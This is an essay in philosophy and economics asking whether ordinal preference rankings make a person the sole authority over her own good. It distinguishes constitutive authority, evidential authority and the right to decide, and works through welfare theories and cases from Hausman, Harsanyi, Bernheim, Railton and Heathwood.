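# Is a Person the Sole Authority over Her Own Good? Ordinal Preference, Welfare and Rational Choice

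## What is an ordinal preference ordering, and what would sole authority over one's good mean?

An ordinal preference ordering is an agent's own ranking of alternatives from better to worse. It gives only their order, so someone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water has not said how much she prefers one drink to another. Economists use such rankings to describe consumers and investors, and decision theorists, who study rational choice in general, use them to describe any agent. Neither group usually adds a separate measure of what is good for the agent that could be used to check her ranking.

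This can seem to imply that a person is the sole authority over her own good. Whether it does depends partly on what an ordinal preference ranking contains and partly on what "authority" means. People use the word for several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

Economists adopted rankings because of a problem with measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), they had largely agreed that people decide by seeking pleasure, and that the amounts of pleasure on offer influence what they do. Preference was derived from pleasure, since a person preferred whatever gave her more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure these amounts accurately, and that social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons of more and less. Preference became the basic notion, and pleasure dropped out of the theory.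 Pareto's argument concerns what an observer can measure, so it leaves open whether people have a good that their preferences might not match.

### The axioms

Let X be a set of alternatives, and write x ≽ y when the agent either prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. Economists commonly assume that her preferences meet three conditions:

- Completeness: for any x and y in X, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.
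- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- Continuity: for any y in X, the alternatives she ranks at least as high as y form a set that includes its own boundary, and so do the alternatives she ranks no higher than y.

A standard textbook by Mas-Colell and co-authors reads x ≽ y as "x is at least as good as y". In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, recommends reading it in terms of preference and indifference instead, because the axioms govern what people prefer, not what is good. A student who learns the theory in the textbook's words can easily come away thinking that it already includes a claim about what is good.

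Completeness is a strong demand. A person may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, and this doesn't seem irrational. Hausman treats completeness as a condition for applying the theory, because people who cannot compare two alternatives cannot choose between them on the basis of reasons.

Transitivity has a better claim to be a requirement of reason, and the best-known argument for it is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. If she starts with A, a dealer can sell her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. The argument assumes that each swap is always worth some sum of money to her, however much she has already spent,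 and critics have questioned this. Transitivity also faces awkward cases, such as a series of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between every adjacent pair, yet she prefers the first cup to the last. One possible reply is that the fault lies in her palate and that an idealised agent would not share it.

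Continuity excludes preferences like those of Helen, a car buyer in Hausman's chapter, who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and considers acceleration only to break ties. She prefers a sluggish car that does 20.1 kilometres to the litre, or 20.01, or 20.001, to a brisk car that does 20, but she prefers the brisk car to a sluggish one that does exactly 20. The cars she prefers to the brisk one therefore get ever closer to a car she likes less than the brisk one, so the set of favoured cars lacks part of its boundary. If efficiency and acceleration vary without gaps, no assignment of numbers can reproduce her ranking. Each level of efficiency would need its own stretch of the number line, running from its slowest car to its fastest, and there are more levels than there can be separate stretches. With a finite set of alternatives, this problem cannot arise and continuity holds automatically.

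### From a ranking to numbers

The economist Gérard Debreu proved that if an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, then (given a technical condition on the set of alternatives) there is a continuous function u such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. This is the ordinal representation theorem, and u is called a utility function. The second half of the theorem, equally important here, is that any change to the numbers that preserves their order yields another utility function that describes the agent exactly as well.

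For a finite set one can see why without a proof. Hausman imagines Jill writing her alternatives on lined paper, preferred ones on higher rows and ones between which she is indifferent on the same row. Because her preferences are complete, everything finds a row. Because they are transitive, nothing needs two rows. She can then number the rows however she likes, so long as higher rows get higher numbers. Suppose she prefers bread to a banana and a banana to an apple:

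| Food | One set of numbers | Another set |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 3 | 1,000 |
| Banana | 2 | 7 |
| Apple | 1 | 6 |

In the left-hand column, the gap between the bread and the banana equals the gap between the banana and the apple, while in the right-hand column the first gap is 993 times the second. Both columns describe the same preferences, and squaring the left-hand numbers, or adding a million to each, would describe Jill just as accurately. So nobody can work out from any of these numbers how much better off she would be with the bread. A stronger theory, which includes preferences among gambles, gives meaning to the relative size of the gaps, but its numbers still indicate only what she prefers and how strongly.

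Utility in this sense is an index, not something people seek. Jeremy Bentham and other early utilitarians wrote of utility as something felt, with an intensity and a duration, and their language is still used although the idea has been dropped. Suppose the shop has run out of bread and Jill takes a banana rather than an apple. The banana's greater utility does not explain her choice, because utility is not a substance that bananas contain more of than apples do. She prefers the banana, perhaps for the taste or because she has bad teeth, and it is assigned the higher number because she prefers it. To call her a utility maximiser is only to say that she ranks no available option above the one she takes. Someone who longed for pain and suffering could equally be a utility maximiser in this sense.

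The axioms also don't rule out any single preference. Yolanda may prefer blueberries to strawberries or the reverse. But if she prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries, she ought to prefer cherries to strawberries. Hausman also gives the example of Peter, who would rather have a side serving of mouse droppings than carrots. An economist using only the theory would find no fault with this preference by itself, but could criticize Peter for combining it with a preference for being healthy over being unhealthy.

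The theory probably cannot be kept quite so free of content. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. He can deny that his preferences are intransitive by insisting that "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" are different outcomes, so that his ranking contains no cycle. Anyone could do the same, and transitivity would then rule out nothing. The philosopher John Broome blocks this move by counting two outcomes as different only where the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other, which requires a view about which preferences are rational. Other philosophers go further and hold that some preferences, such as complete indifference to whatever happens on a future Tuesday, are irrational however well they fit with the agent's others. These standards come from outside the agent's ranking, but they are standards of rational preference, and it takes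 more argument to turn one of them into a standard of what is good for her.

### Choice, preference and judgment

A choice is something a person does. According to Hausman, economists use "preference" to mean a state of mind in which a person compares alternatives in every respect she considers relevant. A preference leads to action only in combination with her beliefs about what she can do and what will follow. A judgment about her own good is narrower, because it concerns only which alternative would be better for her.

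Many economists have tried to describe preference without appealing to a state of mind. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on observable choices alone, an approach that became known as revealed preference theory. If Mimi takes x when she could have had y, her choice reveals that she ranks x at least as high as y. Her choices count as consistent if they obey a rule called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this rule, if she ever takes x when she could have had y, she never takes y and turns down x when she could have either. Economists can prove that if her choices satisfy this axiom across all the relevant sets of options, she acts as if she were consulting a complete and transitive ranking and always choosing the top-ranked options available.

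Hausman uses Romeo to argue that that relation need not be her preference. Romeo finds Juliet in the tomb, believes that she is dead, and takes poison. Juliet is alive, so his options include eloping with her, which he would much prefer to death. In general, a person can prefer x to y and still choose y from the pair because she falsely believes that x is not available.

Defenders of the approach may answer that economists use "preference" in a technical sense, for whatever relation consistent choices generate, and that in this sense Romeo did prefer death. Hausman replies that economists do not confine themselves to that sense. Hillary Clinton had proposed to shut down private prisons, and shares in them rose sharply when Donald Trump was elected. An economist explains the rise by citing investors' beliefs and their preference for higher returns, but investors cannot choose a higher return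 directly. Some philosophers think economists still have good reason, for their own purposes, to set aside the mental causes of choice. That may be right for predicting demand, but it is much less plausible for judging a person's good, because anyone who treats choice as decisive has to say that the poison was best for Romeo. In what follows, a revealed preference is one that an observer infers, possibly wrongly, from choices.

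A person's preferences can also differ from her judgments about what is good for her. Parents buying shoes for a seven-year-old think about the child's feet, and few people who give to disaster relief work out how much they themselves will benefit. Hausman argues that someone can, without contradiction, most want what she believes is worse for her. He therefore rejects the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 claim that someone who prefers x to y must regard himself as better off with x. He adds that economists who define welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, as many do, cannot then define preferences by expected welfare without circularity.

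One of his examples, slightly extended, shows how a person's preference can differ from both her choice and her judgment of what is good for her. Bonnie would enjoy going out with friends, but she has promised to babysit. An economist would say that, all things considered, she prefers to keep her promise. She may still judge that going out would be better for her. Now suppose she goes out because she mistakenly believes the babysitting is tomorrow. An observer who sees only her choice would wrongly infer that she prefers going out to keeping her promise.

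### Three accounts of welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the phrase "good for" to distinguish it from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good and good for its recipients, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. The usual division of theories of welfare follows Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984).

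Hedonists hold that a person's welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. In Bentham's simple version, the value of an experience depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. Whether the person wanted the experience or approved of it matters only if it affects how pleasant her life is.

On preference-satisfaction theories, which philosophers often call desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This requires only that the world turn out as she wants, even if she doesn't feel satisfied or never finds out. The account suits economists because it lets them connect welfare with the rankings they already use.

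Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggests that the good things might include moral goodness, rational activity, knowledge, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty, and that the bad things might include being betrayed, deceived or deprived of liberty. An objective list is an external standard of good, so a person could satisfy every preference she has and still do badly by it.

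Parfit uses a case from James Griffin to show how the theories differ. Near the end of his life, Freud refused pain-killing drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. A simple hedonist has to say that, for those hours, Freud chose what was worse for him. A preference theorist can say that he chose what was better for him because he preferred it. An objective list theorist who includes rational activity on the list may agree that thinking was better for him, but because thinking is valuable, and would say that it was also better for a patient who asked for the drugs. These last two theorists disagree about whether Freud's preference explains why thinking was better for him. Parfit makes the same point about deception, which on a preference theory is bad for people because they do not want it, whereas on an objective list theory they do not want it because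 it is bad for them.

### What "sole authority" might mean

That disagreement over explanation also begins to separate three claims about authority. A person has constitutive authority if her attitude makes something good for her, so that she cannot be mistaken about it in the ordinary way. She has evidential authority if she is the best judge of what is good for her, though a fallible one. She has a right to decide if she is entitled to settle the matter for herself even when she is wrong.

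People ordinarily conflate these, especially in medicine. Kious (2016), in *Respect for autonomy*, considers a diabetic who autonomously refuses insulin. Most people agree that nobody should force it on her, but one may be tempted to add that her refusal means insulin is not even in her interest. Behind this temptation is a view Kious calls "agent-constitution of the good", that an autonomous agent both knows what is best for her and determines it through her desires and goals. He argues that this view is false and that autonomous people can be mistaken about their good, but he keeps the presumption against forcing treatment on them.

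Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes a case that can be used to illustrate all three claims. Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands that the risks are minimal and the benefits substantial, but he refuses because he does not think the surgery is worth the risk. Groll thinks Bob's doctor ought not to operate, even if she thinks the operation would be good for him. If she is right that it would be, and is also the better judge of what is good for him, then Bob has the right to decide but neither of the other two kinds of authority.

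Suppose instead that the patient is a fifteen-year-old who has lived with a feeding tube before, and that hedonism is true. The tube would be bad for her because of the pain and misery it would cause, not because she refuses it. But nobody knows better than she does how bad it was, so her word is the best evidence available. She therefore has evidential authority, although the hospital leaves the decision to her parents.

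An example of constitutive authority on its own requires an extra assumption. Groll's second patient, Carl, needs the same tube and also refuses it, but he is confused about where he is, does not grasp the risks and benefits, and holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. A surrogate therefore decides for him. Suppose, though Groll does not, that whatever best serves Carl's own aims is good for him for that reason alone. Then his aims settle what counts as a good outcome, and no one can correct them by appealing to a higher standard. But he is still a poor judge of which treatment would serve those aims, and the decision is not his.

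Groll's account of the two men helps to explain why a person's right to decide does not rest on having good judgment. Bob's refusal works like an order that only he can give. It excludes considerations of his good from the doctor's deliberation, and would do so even if they were weightier. Groll contrasts this with authority about what is true. A doctor can sensibly treat a patient's demand as a reason to comply even if she thinks no good will come of it, but she can't sensibly treat his claim as a reason for belief if she thinks it is false. Bob's refusal also keeps its force as contrary evidence mounts, unlike an expert's word.

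A person's will can also contribute to her good without determining all of it. Groll thinks that shaping one's own life is part of what makes it go well, and that this may be true even of Carl. His surrogate could then reasonably leave the tube out because having his way would be best for him. This is weaker than constitutive authority, since Carl's wishes count as one good among others that the surrogate has to weigh. "We should do what he wants" can therefore express a view about someone's welfare as easily as a view about his rights.

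The accounts of welfare constrain these claims only loosely. A preference-satisfaction theory fits naturally with constitutive authority, and an objective list theory is hard to reconcile with it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can consistently hold a highly elitist view of well-being and support a strict ban on paternalism, that is, on interfering with people's choices for their own good. Defenders of such a ban disagree about which right it rests on. Groll has argued that paternalism towards competent adults always violates a right to be the only one who acts overridingly for one's own good. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, denies that competent adults have that right.

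The axioms also don't support any of the three claims over the others. Bob's preferences might be complete and transitive, and an economist could write down a utility function for him with the surgery near the bottom. That function would describe Bob accurately whether or not the surgery was good for him, whether or not he was the best judge of that, and whether or not the doctor was free to overrule him. When welfare economists aim to help people move up their own rankings, they rely on a further premise, for example that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, or that people usually prefer what is good for them.

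Welfare-based rationality is the different view that a rational agent does what is best for her own welfare. This requires more than having consistent preferences and following them, since a person can do both while knowingly giving up her own good for a stranger's.

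## Why think that only the agent can settle what is good for her?

Neither the axioms nor the history of economics shows that a person's preferences determine her good, though the history can seem to. Economists used to identify a person's good with her pleasure. When they began using her preferences instead, they were giving up a way of measuring welfare, not discovering that welfare is a matter of preference.

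### From pleasure to rankings

According to *On the notion of measurable utility on a connected and separable topological space* (2023), Pareto accepted that cardinal utility, whose numbers show how much better one thing is than another, was possible in theory but unattainable in practice. Economists still use his comparative notion, mainly because it helps them in demand theory and in general equilibrium theory, which explains how prices across all markets are determined together.

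John Hicks and Roy Allen's two-part "Reconsideration of the Theory of Value" (1934) worked out the theory of demand on this basis. They asked how many apples a consumer would give up for one more loaf of bread, whereas earlier economists had asked how much satisfaction the loaf would give her. If she would give up two apples, and a loaf costs no more than one, she will buy more bread, and economists can predict this without knowing how much she enjoys either food. Samuelson later tried to leave out her state of mind altogether and start from her choices.

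Lionel Robbins had already given economists a general reason for this restraint. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) defined economics as the study of what happens when people can attain some ends only by sacrificing others. He held that the economist is "not concerned with ends as such", whether noble or base. The economics blogger DBx (2023), in *Quotation of the Day*, reproduces the passage and calls the point "almost trite" for a well-trained economist. On this definition, an economist can analyse the choices of both a miser and a philanthropist without asking whether either has chosen well, but this does not show that either is right about his own good.

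Robbins also thought that comparing one person's utility with another's threatened economics' standing as a science, and the "new welfare economics" that emerged in 1939 eliminated such comparisons. Until then, according to *Values in Economic Science*, a significant and vocal part of the profession had refused to accept his strict requirements. The dispute was about what belongs in a science, and in a reply to the economist Roy Harrod, which appears in a 1997 collection as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Robbins called the practical implications of their differences "very slender".

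None of this gives the agent authority of any of the three kinds. Something can be evidence of a fact without making it true, as people's coats would be quite good evidence of how cold it was in a town without thermometers.

### Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy

The economist John Harsanyi defends a principle of preference autonomy in his essay "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", published in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Sen and Williams. The principle holds that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

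Harsanyi first argues against two rival accounts of welfare. He says that hedonism depends on an outdated psychology. When he gives a friend a present, his main purpose is to please the friend, not himself, and someone trying to solve a problem or win a game may care more about succeeding than about the feeling that follows. The other account is the philosopher G. E. Moore's view that welfare consists in "mental states of intrinsic worth", such as those involved in philosophy, friendship and the appreciation of art. Harsanyi objects that people do not pursue only these states, that it is hard to see how anyone could prove that they should, and that Moore's way of identifying the states is obscure.

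Most of these objections concern what people pursue, so they do not settle what is good for people. A hedonist about welfare can agree that Harsanyi was trying to please his friend and still maintain that only Harsanyi's own pleasure was good for Harsanyi. Even defeating both rivals would not leave preferences as the only candidate, because Parfit's list of possible goods includes being a good parent, which is not a mental state.

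Harsanyi's principle therefore depends largely on its own appeal. He allows that a person may want something that is very bad for him, but says this makes sense only if the want conflicts with his own deeper preferences, the ones he would have if he were well informed and reasoned carefully. On this view, constitutive authority belongs to an improved version of the person.

In *Individual preferences and social justice*, De Vita traces the principle's appeal to people's dislike of paternalism. Suppose officials can give a basket of goods to A or B, who are in similar circumstances, but know that B tends to drink and might trade the basket for alcohol. Many people would object if the officials chose A because they consider temperance a better preference than drunkenness. But an official might believe that drink is ruining B's life and still think it is not her business to withhold the basket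 from him for that reason. De Vita rejects discretionary interference in people's choices while looking for a measure of welfare that does not rest on preferences. If he is right about the source of the principle's appeal, that appeal supports a right to decide, and Harsanyi needs a further argument for his conclusion about what is good for B.

In their introduction to the volume, Sen and Williams object that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it. Someone under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom. Harsanyi could reply that she would desire it if she were calm and well informed, but he would then be relying on preferences she does not have.

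### Her life and her experience

Bernheim (2016), an economist who studies how to judge welfare when people choose inconsistently, starts from the more modest premise that "each of us is the best judge of our own well-being." Standard welfare economics combines this premise with two others, that people's judgments follow stable preferences and that people aim to benefit themselves when they choose. Together, the three premises let an economist answer the difficult question of whether Norma is better off with a salad or a sandwich by asking the easier question of which she would choose.

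Bernheim gives two grounds for deferring to Norma. The first, from classical liberalism, is that her views about her life are paramount because it is her life. The second is that experience is private, so she knows how she feels and everyone else has to guess.

We have good reason to let Norma decide how to live, because it is her life. The same kind of reason protected Bob when he refused the feeding tube, and it applies even when the person is mistaken. Someone who owns a house is entitled to decide whether to mend the roof, but she can still be wrong about whether it leaks. Bernheim uses the fact that it is Norma's life to support a premise about who judges best, but it supports a right to decide instead.

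Privacy bears on who judges best, but it can yield at most evidential authority. If Norma has special access to her feelings, there is something she can report accurately or inaccurately. If her attitude alone made the salad good for her, she would not need to observe anything better than other people can. Her access is also limited. She may know best how lonely she is, but not whether her friend is deceiving her or whether she has a disease. If those things affect her welfare, someone else may know more about it than she does. Most choices also concern experiences she has not yet had, and people who have had them may be better guides.

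Bernheim accepts part of this. He distinguishes direct judgments, about what a person wants for its own sake, from indirect judgments, about the means to it. Suppose Norma wants fruit and has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She likes apples better than pears, but she takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas, which she likes better still. Her indirect judgment about the boxes is poor, but there is nothing wrong with her direct judgment about the fruit. Bernheim argues that behavioural economists have found many errors in indirect judgments and none in direct ones. He would therefore defer to direct judgments, and to indirect judgments that rest on correct information.

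His own account of how people make these judgments raises a further problem for the argument from privacy. He doubts that people have an overall sensation of well-being. At a given moment he may be troubled about money, happy about his work, pleased with a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, and he combines these feelings only when he has to make a choice or say how he is doing. If this is correct, he can know each feeling by introspection but not the total, because there is no total until he weighs them. Perhaps, then, his weighing makes the total what it is, which would bring him closer to constitutive authority. But that would require an argument that no way of weighing the feelings is better than any other, and this does not follow from the feelings being private.

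It is easy to slide from evidential to constitutive authority. The textbook chapter *Human well-being* asks who is "best placed" to determine how well my life is going, and gives the subjectivist answer that I am. A few lines later, the answer has become that nobody else can determine what is best for me. But "determine" can mean either "find out" or "make so". I may be the person best placed to find out how my life is going, but my sister could find out too, and she could be right when I am wrong.

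### Doubts about external standards

Suppose Norma knows exactly what eating apples and pears is like and thinks she is better off with apples. Bernheim says that an analyst who weighs her experiences differently can disagree with her, but has "no objective foundation" for declaring his view superior. Harsanyi similarly complains that nobody could prove Moore's standard, and even de Vita concedes that it would be hard to demonstrate an objective conception of welfare directly. It can seem to follow that, since nobody can justify an external standard, the only standard left is the person's own.

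"It is good for people to get what they prefer" is itself a claim about what is good for people, and some people reject it. *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* (Alwood 2023) imagines a man, John, who thines that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When one of his mundane desires is satisfied, he insists that this has done nothing for him. A preference theorist has to tell him that he is mistaken, because she measures his good by his desires, a measure he never agreed to. If an objectivist may not correct John without a proof, neither may she. A thorough sceptic should conclude that nothing is good or bad for John, and therefore that he has no good to be an authority on.

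The preference theorist might argue that the doubt applies only to her opponents. One familiar reason for separating facts from values is that values would be very "queer" things to find in the world, and Railton (2003) lists it among the most important in *Facts and values*. Preferences are ordinary psychological facts, while Moore explained the worth of his mental states by special "nonnatural qualities". This gives the preference theorist an advantage over Moore, but not over a hedonist, since pleasures are as ordinary as preferences. The preference theorist also still has to explain how Norma's preference for apples makes them good for Norma.

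A more limited scepticism is more defensible. Perhaps there are truths about what is good for people, but officials cannot establish them to the satisfaction of those they would coerce. That gives officials a reason to hold back even if some of their judgments are correct, and so supports a person's right to decide for herself.

### A good that leaves her cold

Railton's argument for constitutive authority is more promising because it concerns the connection between a person and her good, rather than what anyone can know or prove. In a passage from 1986 that Alwood quotes, he says that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what she would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive if she were rational and aware. Denying this would give us "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Railton does not make the same claim about every kind of evaluation.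 An act of cruelty may be wrong even if nothing could make the torturer care. But suppose a woman has knowledge, achievements and devoted friends, and would feel no attraction to any of them however clearly she thought about her life. It seems strange to tell her that her life is going very well for her.

Philosophers call this requirement, that a person's good must engage her, the resonance constraint. In *Alienation and the Metaphysics of Normativity*, Samuel describes a parallel worry about reasons for action. If facts about what we have reason to do had no connection with us, they would be like the number of stars in a distant galaxy, which we might reasonably be curious about but which doesn't matter in our lives. He thinks that theories which start from the agent avoid this problem but have the drawback that other people enter only indirectly, for example as objects of the agent's attitudes.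 That drawback is probably less serious for a theory of welfare, which is supposed to be about the person herself.

Alwood shows that philosophers have run several constraints together under one name. One is that a person's good must fit her, another that she must not be alienated from it, a third that it must not leave her emotionally cold, and a fourth that it must be good on her own authority. The fourth would directly establish a form of constitutive authority, and Dale Dorsey, who thinks that people should be "sovereign" over their own good, has something like it in mind. But the fourth constraint can't serve as a premise against objectivists, because it is the claim they deny.

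Alwood thinks that everyone should reject the version about alienation. Suppose John's religious views lead him to misjudge his interests constantly, and his emotions follow his judgments. On a preference theory, his life goes better whenever he gets what he wants, even though he is thoroughly alienated from the improvement. A preference theorist can reply that John is not completely alienated, since he at least wants what he gets. But a hedonist can similarly reply that someone who is enjoying herself is not completely alienated from her enjoyment. Many hedonists are objectivists, because they hold that pleasure is good for people whether or not they want it. They can also accept that nothing can benefit a person if it leaves her cold. An objectivist with a longer list of goods could add that knowledge or friendship benefits a person only if she enjoys it.

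This last addition has an awkward consequence, which Sen and Williams noticed in a discussion of moral importance. If a thing must be desired to have value, but the strength of the desire does not affect how much value it has, then it may be highly valuable while someone desires it very slightly and lose all its value when the desire disappears. The woman's friendships would be worth a great deal to her while she had a slight interest in them, and nothing once she lost it. An objectivist can avoid the sudden drop by letting the benefit shrink gradually as her interest fades, but then her attitudes help determine how much the friendships benefit her, as well as whether they do.

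Even if Railton is right, the woman has much less than sole authority. He claims only that nothing is good for her unless it would attract her if she were rational and aware. Many things might meet this necessary condition without being good for her. Her present ranking can also be wrong, since she may not be rational and aware now. And his claim leaves open why she would be attracted to what is good for her. Perhaps a rational and aware person is drawn to friendship because she can see that it is good for her.

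### Good because she prefers it, or the other way round?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The same question applies to welfare. A person has constitutive authority over her own good only if things are good for her because she prefers them (or has some other favourable attitude towards them). If she prefers them because they are good for her, her preferences respond to something else and can be mistaken, so she has evidential authority at best. Both sides can accept that people usually prefer what is good for them, so showing this is not enough to establish constitutive authority.

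A person's attitudes seem to settle what is good for her in some cases but not in others. Nothing about vanilla ice cream makes it deserve to be liked more than chocolate, so if vanilla is better for Norma, this is surely because she likes it more. It is much less natural to say that being deceived by her husband is bad for her only because she dislikes it. Sobel, in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, argues that a sensible objectivist should accept that a person's attitudes help determine what is good for her in matters like ice cream, without accepting that they do so in every matter.

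A theory is hard to classify if it says that whether ice cream is good for a person depends on her attitudes, but whether knowledge is good for her does not. The philosopher Wayne Sumner had defined subjectivism in two ways. On the first definition, a favourable attitude is always necessary for something to be good for a person. On the second, her good depends on her mind. Responding to Sumner, Sobel points out that the theory would be objective on the first definition and subjective on the second.

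Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, base their own definition on the *Euthyphro*. On their "Revised Euthyphronic View", a theory is subjectivist because of the role it gives to warrantless attitudes in making things good for people. A warrantless attitude is one that the value of its object does not call for, such as a liking for vanilla. A theory might say that friendship benefits Norma only if she enjoys it, and only because friendship is worth enjoying. This theory is objective on their definition, even though it makes her enjoyment indispensable. It implies that Norma can fail to benefit from friendship by not enjoying it, but cannot make a worthless thing good for her by liking it. An objectivist can therefore accept much of what Railton says.

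The most divisive case is John Rawls's grass counter, a man whose one pleasure is counting blades of grass. If warrantless attitudes can make things good for people, counting grass may be very good for him. An objectivist might answer that the good thing is the whole made up of the counting and his enjoyment of it, and that no further attitude of his makes this whole good. A subjectivist can reply that the enjoyment alone explains why the counting is good for him, since it would have made counting pebbles just as good. This reply is convincing about ice cream but less so about the grass counter, because the question concerns his whole life and many people think he is missing something.

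Intermediate views are also possible. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *Hybrid Goods*, argue that some goods, such as friendship, combine value that comes from a person's warrantless attitudes with value that comes from objective features. Norma may be fond of a friend's terrible jokes, though nothing about the jokes warrants her fondness, while the friend's loyalty is good for her on other grounds. Her authority over how good that friendship is for her would then be constitutive but partial.

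Even if subjectivism is true, a person's preferences might not settle what is good for her. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (2025) defends the view that a thing is good for someone if she takes pleasure in it and bad for her if she takes displeasure in it. Suppose Norma prefers an evening at the opera to one at a football match, but takes pleasure only in the football. On this view, her own attitude makes the football good for her, and her preference for the opera is mistaken.

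## Does getting what one prefers make one better off?

The simplest theory that would give a person constitutive authority over her good is that her welfare consists in getting whatever she actually prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people hold this theory in its unqualified form. It is still the natural place to start, because if it were true, an economist could determine a person's good from her preference ranking alone. Philosophers usually respond to counterexamples by adding conditions to the theory, and these conditions tend to depend on facts that no ranking contains.

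One version of the theory, the ranking version, says that x is better for a person than y exactly when she prefers x to y. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends a sum version, in which a person's welfare over any period is the sum of the gains and losses from her separate desires. When she gets something she wants, her life goes better by an amount equal to the intensity of the desire, and when she fails to get it, her life goes worse by the same amount. Only basic desires count, meaning desires for something for its own sake. Someone who wants to turn on a CD player only because she wants to hear the Pixies gains nothing by turning it on unless she hears them. A person must also still want the thing while she has it, so a gadget ordered from an infomercial does her no good if she has lost interest by the time it arrives. The sum version requires intensities, which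 an ordinal ranking does not supply.

### False beliefs

A thirsty walker wants to drink from a river and doesn't know that it is polluted. She prefers drinking to going thirsty, so the ranking version implies that drinking is better for her, although it will make her ill.

A defender of the ranking version can say that she has misidentified her options, as Romeo did in the tomb. Her actual choice is between drinking and then getting sick, or staying thirsty and healthy, and she would prefer the second. This is plausible in the river case, but it gives authority to the preference she would have if she knew more, rather than the one she has. In less familiar cases, she may have no preference between the fully described outcomes until somebody describes them to her.

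Heathwood's reply appeals only to her actual desires. He first compares her life if she drinks with her life if she does not, over the few minutes before any sickness sets in. Over that period, the life in which she drinks is better, since it contains everything the other contains and a quenched thirst as well. Over a week, the life in which she abstains is better, because the sickness frustrates many strong desires. Drinking was therefore good for her in itself but bad for her overall. The same reasoning applies to someone who knows that she needs a tooth drilled but cannot face the dentist.

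This seems right, but it saves the sum version by giving up the authority of her ranking. As she stands on the bank, she prefers drinking, all things considered, but according to the theory she would be better off not drinking. Her desires together determine her good, yet she can be wrong about the total. A bystander who has seen a report on the water and knows how much people dislike vomiting can estimate it better than she can.

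### Strangers, teams and one's own life

In a case of Parfit's, a man meets a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease, and he comes to want very much that she recover. They part, he forgets her, and much later she is cured. It is hard to believe that her cure makes his life go better. Heathwood's theory avoids this implication because it counts only desires that a person still has when they are fulfilled. But this reply doesn't work if the man keeps hoping for years and never hears any news. In 2005 Heathwood thought that the simple theory was probably false because of cases like this one.

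Better information doesn't solve the problem, since the man may already be well informed about the stranger. Decancq's *Taking Preferences Seriously* reviews a 2012 book in which Hausman uses this example and concludes that no amount of correcting people's preferences will remove the difficulty.

Many preference theorists therefore count only preferences about a person's own life, so they need a test for which preferences those are. One possible test excludes a preference if what the person wants could happen even if she did not exist. The stranger could recover even if the man on the train did not exist, so the test excludes his preference that she recover. But it also excludes a fan's preference that his team win, since the team could win without him. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, objects that if a fan wants nothing more than for his team to win, its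 victory is surely good for him. The test also lets in preferences that it should keep out. For example, the man may want to be someone whose fellow passenger recovered, which requires him to exist.

A preference ordering cannot supply a better test, because it ranks whole outcomes without marking which parts of each belong to the person's life. Even a theorist who has marked those parts may be unable to derive a ranking of them from the ordering. Suppose a woman would rather live abroad if her sister is well and at home if her sister is ill. Suppose also that where she lives is part of her own life but her sister's health is not. Her preferences over whole outcomes may be complete and transitive, but there is no answer to which place she prefers when only her own life is considered.

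In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett instead asks for whose sake someone wants something. A parent can want her child to win an award for the child's sake or for her own. If only what people want for their own sake counts toward their welfare, the man on the train gains nothing from the cure, because he wanted it for the stranger's sake, while the fan may well gain from the victory. This handles both cases better than the test of existence does. However, two parents could rank every outcome identically even though one wants the award for her child's sake and the other for her own, so the theorist again needs a fact that the ordering leaves out. The theorist also has to explain what it means to want something for one's own sake without saying that it means wanting it because it would be good for oneself, since that would rely on the notion of welfare the theory is meant to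 explain.

A theorist might instead require that the person know she has got what she wanted. This excludes a recovery the man never hears about. But if the same rule applies to losses, a woman whose husband successfully deceives her is no worse off for it, and avoiding this conclusion was one reason to prefer a preference theory to hedonism. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, points out that rival theories also face contested cases, and that people who accept a preference theory may disagree about these. He is right that disagreement about cases does not refute the theory. But until its defenders take a side, they have not said which of a person's preferences determine her good.

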